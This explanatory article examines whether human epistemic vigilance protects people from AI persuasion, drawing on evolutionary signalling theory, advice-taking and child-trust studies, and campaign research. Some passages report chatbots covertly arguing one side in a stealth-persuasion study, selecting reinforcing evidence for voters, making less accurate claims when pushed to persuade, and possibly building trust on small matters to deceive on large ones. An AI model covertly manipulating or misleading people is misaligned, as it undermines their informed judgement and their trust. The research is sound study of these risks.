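# Epistemic vigilance and whether human resistance to persuasion protects people from AI

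## What epistemic vigilance is, and the protection it is said to give

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental mechanisms people use to assess a claim, and the person making it, before they accept it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) set out the idea in *Epistemic Vigilance*. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of the paper's co-authors, has since argued that these mechanisms make people hard to mislead, so mass persuasion tends to fail. If Mercier is right, much of the current fear of persuasive AI is exaggerated. Critics reply that people check less than he thinks, or that they check human speakers well but machines badly.

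In 2026 a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom to vote for. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), Claude first declined. Taylor, a liberal Democrat, then asked for links to progressive groups and help voting strategically. She was torn over the mayor's race and wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman. Such advice can be wrong. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots recommend candidates and also get voting facts wrong.

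A listener like Taylor can evaluate such advice before she votes. She already knows something about the candidates, she has some idea of how much Claude knows and whose interests it serves, and she can judge whether its reasons hold.

### Vigilance, distrust and gullibility

Sperber and colleagues propose that humans have "a suite of cognitive mechanisms" aimed at the risk of being misinformed. In their account, people face this risk constantly because they depend on others for most of what they know, and speakers and listeners have conflicting aims. A listener normally wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to have some effect on the listener and does best to say whatever will produce it, true or false.

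Vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, yet each tracks where the others are heading, mostly without noticing, and watches more closely when someone seems absent-minded or aggressive. The opposite of vigilance is blind trust, and a vigilant listener may end up either trusting or distrusting a speaker.

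A listener has to extend some trust merely to understand a speaker, so vigilance is not general scepticism. In one of the paper's examples, Andy, who thinks Joan is an underpaid junior academic, objects that champagne is too expensive for her to bring to dinner, and Barbara answers that Joan has money. To make sense of the answer, Andy must take it to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because that would be worth telling him if it were true. Only then can he decide whether to believe it. The listener's trust is tentative at first, and it becomes acceptance if vigilance turns up no reason to doubt.

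A gullible listener accepts claims regardless of how reliable they seem. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, distinguishes gullibility from vigilance more precisely using two quantities from signal detection theory: sensitivity, or how well a person tells sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion, or how readily the person accepts claims in general. Suppose someone hears 80 true claims and 20 false ones. Someone who accepts everything believes all 20 false claims, while someone who rejects everything also rejects the 80 true ones. Rejecting every second claim at random would halve the number of false claims accepted but also reject 40 true ones, because it changes the criterion without improving sensitivity. A listener who rejects 15 of the false claims and only five of the true ones shows the sensitivity that vigilance is supposed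 to provide. Kubsch adds that listeners should be judged on the evidence they have. Someone who trusts a claim they had no reason to doubt has judged well even if it turns out to be false, so vigilance can work properly and still let an error through.

### The parts of vigilance

Plausibility checking comes first in Mercier's account. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he explained that people compare what they hear with what they already know. To understand the claim that there is an elephant in the backyard, for example, people have to think of elephants and backyards, and most of what they know about both conflicts with the claim.

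Sperber and colleagues use the term coherence checking for comparing a new claim with what one already believes. Nobody could compare a claim with everything they believe, but understanding it already brings a few related beliefs to mind, so checking it against those takes little extra effort. When the claim conflicts with a belief, the outcome depends on the source and on how firmly the listener holds the belief. People ignore a drunk who reports a white elephant around the corner. Someone who guessed that Gil was in his early twenties drops the guess when Gil says he is 29. The choice is harder when a trusted friend, Lucy, says that Gil is 22 and the listener believes he is a doctor. Hardly anyone qualifies so young, so the listener must give up either some trust in Lucy or the belief about Gil's job.

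The check works only against claims that conflict with a person's existing beliefs, so a false claim that fits those beliefs meets little opposition. Taylor had asked for progressive sources, so the advice was unlikely to conflict with much that Taylor already believed. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society, warned in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a voter's leaning, leaving the voter "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Mercier accepts that people preserve their own mistakes in this way, but attributes those mistakes to them rather than to a persuader.

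Judging competence means asking whether the speaker is likely to know. People believe a friend's news about a common acquaintance if the friend has seen her recently, and they take a computer problem to whoever fixed the last one. These judgements rest on access to information and past success, and they ought to be specific to a topic. But that takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues note that people often rely on general impressions instead. They cite an experiment in which participants rated the trustworthiness of faces after a tenth of a second, and the ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without time pressure. Impressions of chatbots may also spread across topics. Jeremiah Hain, a psychotherapist who routinely used ChatGPT for small tasks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he respected its intelligence, and he used it to choose a candidate for mayor.

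Listeners also judge a speaker's benevolence, because a well-informed speaker may still want to mislead them. Mercier distinguishes between the speaker's short-term and long-term incentives. In a poker game, a brother's advice to fold isn't credible because he gains if it is followed. Outside the game, he has little reason to lie and a relationship to protect. People judge benevolence more by what they know of a speaker's motives than by the speaker's manner. This helps them, because the research that Sperber and colleagues review finds that people are poor at detecting lies from behaviour, even when the liars are three years old. A chatbot's motives are harder to judge. It seems to have nothing to gain from a mayoral election, though its developer may want a particular result. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes that people who suspect human advisers of bias rely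 more on AI instead because they see it as neutral.

Evaluating arguments lets a listener accept a conclusion without taking the speaker's word for it. For example, Barbara thinks that their friend Steve has a new girlfriend, and Andy doubts it. Barbara says that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy can then see for himself that a girlfriend would explain the visits. The listener usually still has to trust the speaker to some extent, because Andy may have only Barbara's word for the visits, and it is often easier to see that a conclusion follows than to find out whether the premises are true. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter, opened some of the links behind Claude's summary of the candidates. Powers spent one hour on research for this vote, compared with perhaps 20 for the previous one, and checking every link would have used up much of the time saved.

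### Open vigilance

Mercier calls the whole system open vigilance. He describes the term as a rebranding of epistemic vigilance, but it puts more emphasis on openness. On his account, checking what they are told makes it safer for people to learn from others. They start out cautious, with only the beliefs they have formed through perception and inference, and accept more information as they find reasons to. Plausibility checking leads them to resist claims that don't fit those beliefs, though a good argument or a trusted source can overcome this resistance.

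Mercier makes the unusual prediction that people too tired or distracted to evaluate a message stop changing their minds. If people believed first and checked afterwards, exhaustion would instead make them easy to persuade. He also expects most errors to come from caution, with people rejecting good information more often than they accept bad information. In his view, this is much like refusing to lend a neighbour a drill, where the owner keeps the drill and loses only a future favour, which is harder to picture.

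### The protection argument

Mercier doubts mass persuasion because of how these parts of epistemic vigilance apply to something like a subway advertisement. Passengers know who is addressing them but little about the advertiser's competence. They suspect a conflict of interest, and the advertisement has no room for a long argument. Neither trust nor argument can overcome the plausibility check, so passengers react mostly according to whether the message fits what they already thought. According to a Social Science Research Council page, Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) claims that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers fail.

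1. People have mechanisms that assess communicated information and its source.
2. These mechanisms make mass persuasion mostly fail.
3. AI persuasion is persuasion of the same kind.
4. So AI persuasion will mostly fail too.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and others who think that people believe by default deny premise 1, or at least weaken it. If people start checking what they hear only after something makes them suspicious, they won't check a speaker who doesn't arouse their suspicion.

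Premise 2 claims that mass persuasion mostly fails and that vigilance is the reason. Widespread false beliefs seem to count against the first claim, but on Mercier's demand-side account, people hold many of these beliefs because the beliefs suit them, not because someone fooled them. The 2010 paper makes a weaker claim than the premise requires. It concluded that the mechanisms of vigilance are not geared to filtering information on the scale of a population, and do not stop mistaken ideas and undeserved reputations from spreading through it. The second claim matters just as much, because if advertisements fail because hardly anyone attends to them, their failure is poor evidence that people would resist a persuader they willingly talk to for an hour.

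Critics who write about AI mostly dispute premise 3. Kubsch argues that a machine's fluent, confident prose seems trustworthy whether or not it is, which makes the cues listeners use less reliable. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) suggests that machine-written text may not trigger checks that evolved for human speakers. These arguments are theoretical so far, and Kubsch grants that the effect of a vigilant disposition remains untested, especially when the AI is confidently wrong.

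Mercier's own explanation of why advertising fails gives a second reason to doubt premise 3. A chatbot has time to argue and can answer objections, so it can get past the plausibility check in a way that a poster can't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that AI models persuaded people more in conversation than through a written message. Trust may also help a chatbot get past the check. If a chatbot has been right for months about recipes and spreadsheets, its user has real evidence that it is competent, and a vigilant user will therefore scrutinize its claims less.

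Other objections are compatible with all three premises. A persuader that fails with nearly everyone may still ruin the few people it does persuade, as happens in fraud. A chatbot can also influence a voter by mentioning certain candidates first, without asserting anything the voter could check.

### How researchers measure persuasion

To measure how well a message persuades people, researchers randomly assign them to a treatment group, which receives the message, or a control group, which does not. Both groups then answer the same question, and the persuasive effect is the difference between their average answers. Opinions also change for other reasons, such as the week's news, but random assignment means those reasons affect both groups alike.

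Suppose ten people rate their support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The five in the control group answer 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, and the five in the treatment group answer 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. The averages are 50 and 60, so the effect is 10 percentage points (pp). With only five people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, which is why real experiments use hundreds or thousands of people.

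Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. In the control group the answers lie 30, 15, 0, 15 and 30 points from the average. The squares of those distances average 450, and the square root of 450 is about 21.2. The effect is therefore

(60 − 50) / 21.2 ≈ 0.47 SD.

The same 10 points would make a full standard deviation in a group whose answers had a spread of only 10.

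Percentage points have two meanings in this research, and confusing them can make an effect look nearly twice as large. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured attitudes to a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Some participants had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Others spent eight weeks using a chatbot that slipped such arguments into conversations on related subjects (stealth persuasion). The researchers reported the results in three units. For the third, they treated one question as a ballot, counting supporters as yes votes and everyone else as no votes.

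| | Standard deviations | Five-point scale | Imagined ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 points | 21 pp |
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 0.05 points | 1 pp |

A five-point scale is four points wide, so 0.49 points is about 12% of its length. The ballot figure is larger because a modest shift can move many people across a dividing line if they were already close to it. Hackenburg and colleagues report points on a scale of agreement, so their results are comparable to the 12%, not to the ballot figure of 21. They found that conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a static message in relative terms, which is an absolute difference of 2.94 percentage points.

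A small effect can also have causes other than resistance. In the stealth group of Velez and colleagues, basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of participants, and the average includes them. They had no argument to resist, so the stability of their views isn't evidence of vigilance.

### Reasons and manipulation

A persuasive effect of 10 points may come from honest argument or from deceit. *Under the Influence* (2026) follows a common usage in psychology, where "persuasion" covers both the benevolent kind found in teaching and the malevolent kind found in manipulation. The distinction matters to the protection argument because people who yield to good reasons are doing what Mercier says they should.

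Persuading by reasons means giving listeners considerations they can weigh, and that still count once they know what the speaker wants. Manipulation works by corrupting or bypassing the listener's checks. An invented statistic corrupts the evaluation of an argument, a false credential corrupts the judgement of the speaker's competence, and a hidden motive corrupts the judgement of the speaker's benevolence. Relying on a speaker's authority is not manipulation in itself, since most people have no other way to learn what a doctor knows. Mercier says there is no evidence that subliminal advertising works, though it was supposed to bypass the checks altogether.

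Actual conversations mix the two. The stealth chatbot gave arguments that users could weigh, but it hid its instruction to argue one side, so users had no cue that it was meant to persuade them. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, but this instruction also made the strongest models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims may not have caused the increase in persuasion, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

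Even when a chatbot tells users it should not manipulate them, it may not be fully clear whether it is manipulating them. When Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, went through his ballot with ChatGPT, it said that it should not try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson controlled the criteria, but ChatGPT still selected the evidence, and Batista told NPR that AI companies do not disclose how their models choose their sources.

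## Why listeners should have evolved to be hard to fool

The argument that resistance to persuasion protects people from AI begins with the claim that people have mechanisms for assessing what others tell them. Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect such mechanisms. Communication lasts only if listeners benefit from it, and listeners who believed everything would often be worse off.

Biologists first developed this reasoning for animals. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animals signal mainly to manipulate one another. They revised this view in 1984, arguing that a theory of signals has to consider the receiver's interests as well as the sender's. In *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, Sperber (2001) contrasts their 1978 view with that of the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought God had given people a tendency to speak the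 truth and a matching tendency to believe what they hear. Sperber finds both views too extreme.

### Both sides have to gain

Sending a signal takes time and energy and may attract predators. If senders gain nothing from it on average, selection favours those that stay silent. Receivers can lose food or end up in danger by acting on a misleading signal. If responding harms them on average, selection favours those that ignore the signal, and once nobody responds, senders gain nothing by sending it. Mercier, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, compared such receivers to cave animals that lose their sight because they have no use for it. A signal that has lasted for many generations has therefore probably benefited both senders and receivers.

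Communication can work even between animals whose interests conflict. Some gazelles jump on the spot when they see a pack of dogs. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the jumping spares both sides a chase the dogs would probably lose. A mother and her foetus share far more interests, yet Mercier points out that they fail to communicate about food. The foetus gains by asking for more than the mother should give, and it has no honest way to show how much it needs. Both produce large amounts of hormones, and the foetus ends up with about as much food as it would have got anyway.

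Listeners can gain on average from responding to signals even if responding is sometimes disastrous. An anglerfish's lure looks like the prey of other fish, which swim up to it and get eaten. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest signalling made simple*, explain that selection has done little to stop this because anglerfish are rare compared with the real food that the lure resembles.

Sperber applies the same reasoning to a single act of human communication:

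| | Listener trusts | Listener distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is truthful | Both gain | Speaker wastes effort, listener gains nothing |
| Speaker is untruthful | Speaker gains, listener loses | Speaker wastes effort, listener gains nothing |

What a speaker gains from a message depends only on whether the listener believes it, though telling the truth often serves speakers best. Listeners do best by matching their trust to how reliable the speaker is in the situation, because trusting everybody would invite deception and trusting nobody would keep them from learning anything from others.

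### When listening pays

A little arithmetic shows how good this matching has to be. Let p be the share of messages that are honest, b the gain from believing a true one and c the loss from believing a false one. A listener who believes everything gets, on average,

pb − (1 − p)c

per message, so listening pays only if pb is greater than (1 − p)c.

Suppose 80% of messages are honest, and a listener gains 1 by believing a true message and loses 5 by believing a false one. For example, a true tip about where to find fruit might save an hour's search, while a false one might lead into an ambush. A listener who believes everything then averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 per message, and would do better to ignore every message, even though most are true. With these payoffs, believing everything breaks even only when five in six messages are honest.

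If the listener has an imperfect check that catches half the lies and wrongly rejects a tenth of the truths, they accept 72 true messages and 10 false ones out of every 100. They now gain an average of 0.72 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.22 per message instead of taking a loss. Rejecting half of all messages at random would only have reduced the loss to 0.1 per message.

This listener still believes half of the lies it hears, and about one in eight of the messages it accepts is false. The evolutionary argument therefore gives reason to expect only that people are fooled rarely enough to benefit from listening, which is a weaker claim than the usual summary. Such listeners may still be wrong quite often. Sperber concludes that a significant share of the beliefs people get from others is probably false, even when communication works as it should.

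How much checking to expect also depends on how honest speakers are. The same check gives very different results as honesty rises:

| Honest messages | Believing everything | Using the check |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Above about 96%, the check does more harm by rejecting truths than good by rejecting lies, even if checking takes no effort. Something other than vigilance might have kept speakers honest, so the survival of communication alone doesn't show that listeners were vigilant.

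### What keeps signals honest

Some signals stay honest because faking them would harm the sender more than the deception would help. The best-known version of this idea is the handicap hypothesis, which holds that a huge tail burdens a weak peacock more than a strong one, so only strong peacocks grow the largest tails. Chisausky and colleagues correct a common misunderstanding of this idea by pointing out that honest senders need not bear any burden, provided that a dishonest sender would lose more than it gained. For example, paper wasps have facial markings that indicate how well they fight. Producing the markings probably burdens a wasp very little, but other wasps attack a weak wasp that has the face of a strong one.

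If sender and receiver rank the possible outcomes in the same order, the sender gains nothing by lying, so signals can stay honest without any penalty for lying. Chisausky and colleagues take this point from John Maynard Smith and David Harper's book *Animal Signals* (2003). Krebs and Dawkins expected signals between such partners to become "conspiratorial whispers" that take little effort to produce. Between rivals, they expected an arms race between manipulative senders and sceptical receivers, with signals that take ever more effort, as Noble recounts in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*.

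Speaking takes little effort, even between rivals. Telling someone that the river is safe to cross takes the same breath whether or not it is true, so the effort is no evidence of honesty. Honesty must therefore depend on shared interests, a later penalty for lying, or a listener who checks.

Speakers and listeners sometimes share interests. Sperber and colleagues give the examples of parents teaching their children and people coordinating a joint task. But people also talk to buyers, rivals and other people's relatives, whose interests only partly overlap with their own.

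Penalties that come after a deception can explain more cases of honest communication. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* describes a simple model in which agents have no memory and no interest in being truthful, but will punish anyone who has just deceived them. Harsh punishment generally made signals reliable, while some deception persisted under milder punishment. Among people, the penalty is often a bad reputation, so someone who lies may not be believed later.

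Sperber doubts that reputation is enough to keep speakers honest. People go on believing relatives, friends and politicians who have lied to them, and he thinks this is often sensible. A lie told in one situation is weak evidence about what the speaker will say in another. Ignoring someone altogether also means losing information, because everyone knows things that nobody else can report, if only about themselves. Speakers can therefore get away with occasional lies. Some lies even improve a speaker's standing, as when a courtier flatters a ruler who values loyalty more than accuracy. Reputation also spreads through gossip, and *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* notes that almost all models of it assume honest gossip, although people lie about each other to gain an advantage. Since a lie damages a reputation only if somebody finds out, a community that relies on reputation still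 needs members who check what they are told, at least afterwards.

### Did vigilance begin with gullibility?

Sperber describes how this checking could have developed through an "evaluation-persuasion arms race". Listeners began to compare claims with each other and with what they already believed, since a lie is hard to keep consistent. Speakers responded by displaying their consistency, using words such as "if" and "therefore". Listeners then became better at examining arguments, and speakers became better at making them, including unsound arguments that could pass a quick check.

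Mercier, though he has worked closely with Sperber, rejects the idea that vigilance evolved through an arms race, in which people started out gullible and added defences as manipulators improved. In *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, an essay in Reason magazine, he compares this idea to the contest between computer viruses and security software, which neither side has won. In his view, arms races generally preserve the status quo in this way. But human communication has expanded enormously. People exchange far more information than any other primate, and it influences them far more.

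He prefers a comparison with diet. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves, and won't eat even those off a flat surface. Rats and humans will try almost anything that looks edible, so they have to be more careful about poison. On this view, our ancestors responded to only a few fixed signals, and people became more open to what others told them and more vigilant about it at the same time. He therefore predicts that when people are too tired or distracted to use these newer mechanisms, they should fall back on the old conservatism and reject most of what they hear.

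Mercier's evidence for the starting point is weak. He relies on living apes, though he grants that chimpanzees are not our ancestors. In the interview he says that chimpanzees ignore a pointing finger because they are sceptical and have little reason to trust each other, but in the essay he says that they do not understand it. If they ignore pointing because they do not understand it, their behaviour is little evidence of distrust.

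Mercier also cites the American prisoners of the Korean War. Their captors supposedly tried to break down their ability to think, and 23 of about 4,400 went to China afterwards. He believes none of the 23 was a genuine convert and that they went because they had collaborated in the camps and feared prosecution at home. These numbers are evidence against the popular idea of brainwashing. But they are a poor test of whether exhaustion makes people stubborn, because the prisoners knew their captors were enemies and had reason to distrust them from the start.

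Sperber's arms-race account can survive most of this criticism. It doesn't require our ancestors to have been gullible, and it can explain why communication expanded, because arguments let listeners accept true claims from people they don't trust. Sperber's extreme example is a notorious liar who can still convince an audience of a mathematical truth by giving a clear proof. The remaining disagreement matters for AI because a sufficiently advanced persuader could overwhelm vigilance if it resembles security software. If Mercier is right, people will mostly ignore a persuader that gives them no good reason to listen, however advanced it is.

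### Honest speakers or vigilant listeners?

In *The evolution of testimony*, Michaelian (2013) makes the most direct challenge to the evolutionary argument. He accepts that people are not deceived too often, but thinks this is mainly because speakers are usually honest. In his view, listeners mostly believe what they are told without checking for lies.

Michaelian distinguishes the claim that communication would collapse without vigilance from the claim that it would survive, but listeners do better with vigilance. In the worked example, the first claim holds when 80% of messages are honest and the second when 95% are. He argues that neither claim supports constant, automatic monitoring for dishonesty. In experiments, people detect lies barely better than chance, and the limited research on everyday life suggests that most people lie infrequently, though a few lie a great deal. Monitoring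 also takes attention, and questioning a speaker closely is unpleasant and impolite. Michaelian thinks people make this effort only when a speaker's behaviour is plainly odd.

Michaelian attributes speakers' honesty to the drawbacks of lying. Liars risk punishment if they are caught, and most people feel bad about lying. The most important drawback in his account is that lying is harder than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent a consistent story, suppress the true one and watch the listener for signs of doubt.

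Part of the reply is that Michaelian defines vigilance more narrowly than Sperber and colleagues do. He discusses only vigilance towards dishonesty, and leaves open how well people judge a speaker's competence. He also counts only detection at the time of speaking, so a listener who discovers a lie a week later and stops believing the liar is showing "a normal sensitivity to evidence", not vigilance. Sperber and colleagues treat adjusting trust to a speaker's record as a central part of vigilance, so by their definition vigilant listeners do some of the punishing that Michaelian relies on.

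*The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar, 2016) offers an explanation of honesty that supports this reply. It proposes that people evolved to be honest because others chose their partners carefully. Someone who only pretended to be a good partner risked exposure, so the most effective way to look like one was to be one. Among the Martu, for example, the hunters chosen most often for joint hunts were the most generous, not the most skilled. This example is about sharing meat rather than telling the truth, but Heintz and colleagues use "honesty" broadly enough to include both. Their account is a hypothesis, but it shows why a high rate of honesty cannot settle the dispute, since we would expect speakers to be honest if listeners had been vigilant for a long time.

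This reply still leaves a problem for the argument that vigilance protects people from AI. If vigilance did make speakers honest, and listeners now rely on that honesty, they would be safe among people who feel guilt, find lying tiring and fear exposure. A machine may not have any of these reasons to avoid lying. Its honesty depends on how its developers trained it and on what the people using it have told it to do.

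### What changes when the sender is a machine

Selection can only fit a mechanism to conditions that have already occurred. Adaptive lag occurs when conditions change faster than the mechanism does. Michaelian himself raises the possibility, in a footnote, that a strong tendency to believe others helped people in small groups, where they could easily find out later who had lied, but no longer helps them among large numbers of strangers whom they meet once.

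Mercier grants that there is a mismatch between past and present but thinks it "isn't that dramatic". He points out that people can now buy almost unlimited calories, yet even most overweight people exceed their needs by only about 10%. He believes people handle information similarly well. But eating 10% too much every day is enough to make someone seriously overweight, so his comparison also shows that a small average error can do considerable harm if it always goes in the same direction.

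Lag should be worst where people are least able to learn whom to trust. Much of vigilance is learned, since people keep track of who has been right and revise their opinions, and they can do this with a chatbot too. But learning requires feedback. A bad meal makes an omnivore ill within hours, whereas someone who gets bad advice about a pension may not find out for 20 years.

AI changes some of the conditions that kept human speakers honest more than it changes others. One of them, repeated dealings, may even become more common. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day has more experience of it than of most human advisers, and can check many of its answers. But the developer can replace the model behind a familiar name, in which case some of that experience is of a system that no longer exists. A sender could also be reliable on small matters in order to deceive people on a large one.

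How much an AI's lies can damage its operator's reputation depends on who the operator is. A well-known company has a great deal to lose if the public discovers that its chatbot deceives people, though the public may be slow to find out because each user sees only their own conversations. Whoever runs a network of anonymous accounts has almost nothing to lose, because they can abandon an exposed account and open another, whereas paper wasps can punish a cheat because it can't change its face.

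The number of speakers changes most. In a small community, each liar was one person with limited time, and there was some reason to treat a story heard from five people as five separate reports. One operator can now run thousands of accounts that appear to be independent, each producing messages at almost no cost. This lowers p, the share of honest messages, even if every human speaker remains as honest as before. With the stakes in the worked example, if p falls from 95% to 80%, a listener who believes everything goes from gaining 0.70 per message to losing 0.20. A listener with the imperfect check still gains 0.22, provided the check catches the same share of lies from a machine as it did from a neighbour.

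## Evidence that people weigh what they hear and that mass persuasion mostly fails

The evolutionary argument can't show how well vigilance works. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviewed experiments on how people judge claims, speakers and arguments, and concluded that they judge them well. He allowed that people might still be gullible towards modern marketing and propaganda, which vigilance did not evolve to handle. So he also looked at the effects of campaigns, advertising and propaganda, and found that they rarely change many minds.

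### How far people move towards advice

Most research on advice uses one simple task. Someone estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees another person's estimate and may revise their own. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that they cross:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses 400 kilometres, sees an estimate of 600 and settles on 460, the weight is 60/200, or 0.3.

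*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser sounded expert. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

When two estimates are independent and equally reliable, the best weight is 50%, because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose each has an expected squared error of 1. Someone who moves a share w of the way then has an expected squared error of

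(1 − w)² + w².

The expected squared error is 1 for a listener who ignores the advice, 0.5 for one who moves halfway towards it and 0.58 for one who moves 30% of the way. The listener who moves 30% still gets 84% of the possible benefit, so excess caution does little harm when the adviser is no better than the listener. It does more harm when the adviser is much better. If the adviser's expected squared error is 0.25, moving 80% of the way is best and reduces the listener's error to 0.2. Moving 48% of the way reduces it only to 0.33.

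Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found this pattern with artificial advisers. They asked 89 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven computer agents of differing skill. People relied more on the better agents, but gave their own judgement too much weight even when the researchers told them how accurate each agent was. Their performance suffered most from this when the best agents were advising them. People who treat AI this way would be hard to mislead, but they would miss much of its help.

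People may be less cautious than the averages suggest. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) recounts Soll and Larrick's objection that people may mix strategies. Someone who ignores seven of ten pieces of advice and adopts the other three outright gives advice the same average weight as someone who always moves 30% of the way towards it, but will sometimes accept a false answer completely.

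In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested whether people discount advice simply because they know the reasons for their own opinion and can't see the adviser's. In one experiment, 99 Americans estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then saw another participant's answers beside their own. On the sixth question, the researchers presented an arbitrary number as the participant's own answer, and the participant's real answer as the advice. Those who didn't notice the switch favoured the arbitrary number, although any reasons they'd had supported the other one. In another experiment, time pressure did not weaken the preference for the answer presented as one's own, which fits Mercier's prediction that people who can't evaluate a message will stick to their views. Trouche and colleagues, who include Mercier, attribute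 the preference to an evolved caution towards what others say.

This experiment also shows a failure of vigilance. The participants who missed the switch believed a false statement about what they had answered minutes earlier, presumably because they had no reason to suspect the experimenters.

### Whom children believe

Children choose between informants from an early age. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (2020) describes the standard experiment, in which a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. Both then offer a name for an object the child has never seen, and preschool children tend to accept the name from the person who was right before. Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn from Others*, reviewed 63 papers on 6,525 participants and found that even the youngest groups chose selectively. Children's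 explicit understanding that competence makes a person reliable developed later.

A speaker's record can outweigh a confident manner. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (2014), preschoolers who knew nothing else about two speakers agreed with the confident one 58.8% of the time. When they had seen the confident speaker make mistakes about familiar animals, they agreed only about 40% of the time. But they had to know the animals to notice the mistakes, and people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

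Protection against deliberate deception takes longer to develop. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception* (2009), Mascaro and Sperber found that three-year-olds prefer information from someone kind to information from someone mean, but children don't understand that what a liar tells them is false until they are four. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children’s interpretation of unfamiliar signals* (2019) describes an experiment in which an adult repeatedly misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was. Children who saw the adult put an arrow in the wrong place soon learned to look elsewhere, while those who heard the adult name the wrong place kept believing the adult.

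Children also use shortcuts when they can't check a speaker's record. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, gave 225 children aged four to 11 a choice between a puppet that said "a dibleur is a dibleur" and one that said a dibleur is a bird. The children preferred the informative puppet, though not when its claims were plainly wrong. In a second study, children also thought that speakers who gave more information knew more. This is a reasonable assumption about people, who usually need to know a subject well to say much about it, but a language model can produce a great deal of detail, accurate or not.

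*Living in a digital ecology* reports that three- and four-year-olds trusted robots and voice assistants according to how accurate they had been, but generally trusted humans even after the humans had made mistakes. In Toshio Yamagishi's experiments with adults, cited in Harkness's (2020) review of Mercier's book, the most trusting participants were also the best at working out who deserved trust.

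### Strong and weak arguments

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier described experiments with short logical and mathematical puzzles. Most people get these wrong at first and feel sure they are right, but they change their minds quite easily when someone gives them a good argument for the correct answer.

Political arguments have no correct answer to compare them with, so researchers usually ask other people how strong they seem. For *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), 30 students rated 16 arguments for renovating a public swimming pool on a five-point scale. Saving energy averaged 4.43, while removing scratches from the tiles averaged 2.23. In the experiments, weak arguments undermined the effect of a strong one, so people were not simply counting arguments. But "strong" here means that students found the argument convincing, so such experiments can't show whether people prefer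 sound arguments to unsound ones that look good.

People who don't understand an answer may still accept it on trust. In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (2019), most participants misjudged which of two lines was longer. Most of the participants who got it wrong then accepted the correct answer from someone presented as an expert, except in one Japanese group. When they later argued for this answer, many did not mention the expert. Some, including 24% of the Americans, claimed instead that the line looked longer, though it hadn't to them. Their listeners would then have little chance of checking where the belief came from.

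### Election campaigns

These experiments show that people can weigh what they hear when researchers ask them to. Election campaigns are a harder test because the persuaders are professionals with large budgets. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 40 earlier studies of American campaigns and added nine of their own. When campaigns contacted voters within two months of a general election, the average effect on how they voted was zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that such contact persuades one voter in 800, and they think the evidence allows for one in 175 at most.

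Kalla and Broockman's own studies tested doorstep conversations. Canvassers from the organisation Working America asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on it. In the experiments, canvassers talked to a comparison group about something else. Nearly all of the studies found no effect on whom voters supported on election day. Voters can't simply have ignored the message, because canvassers delivered it in person.

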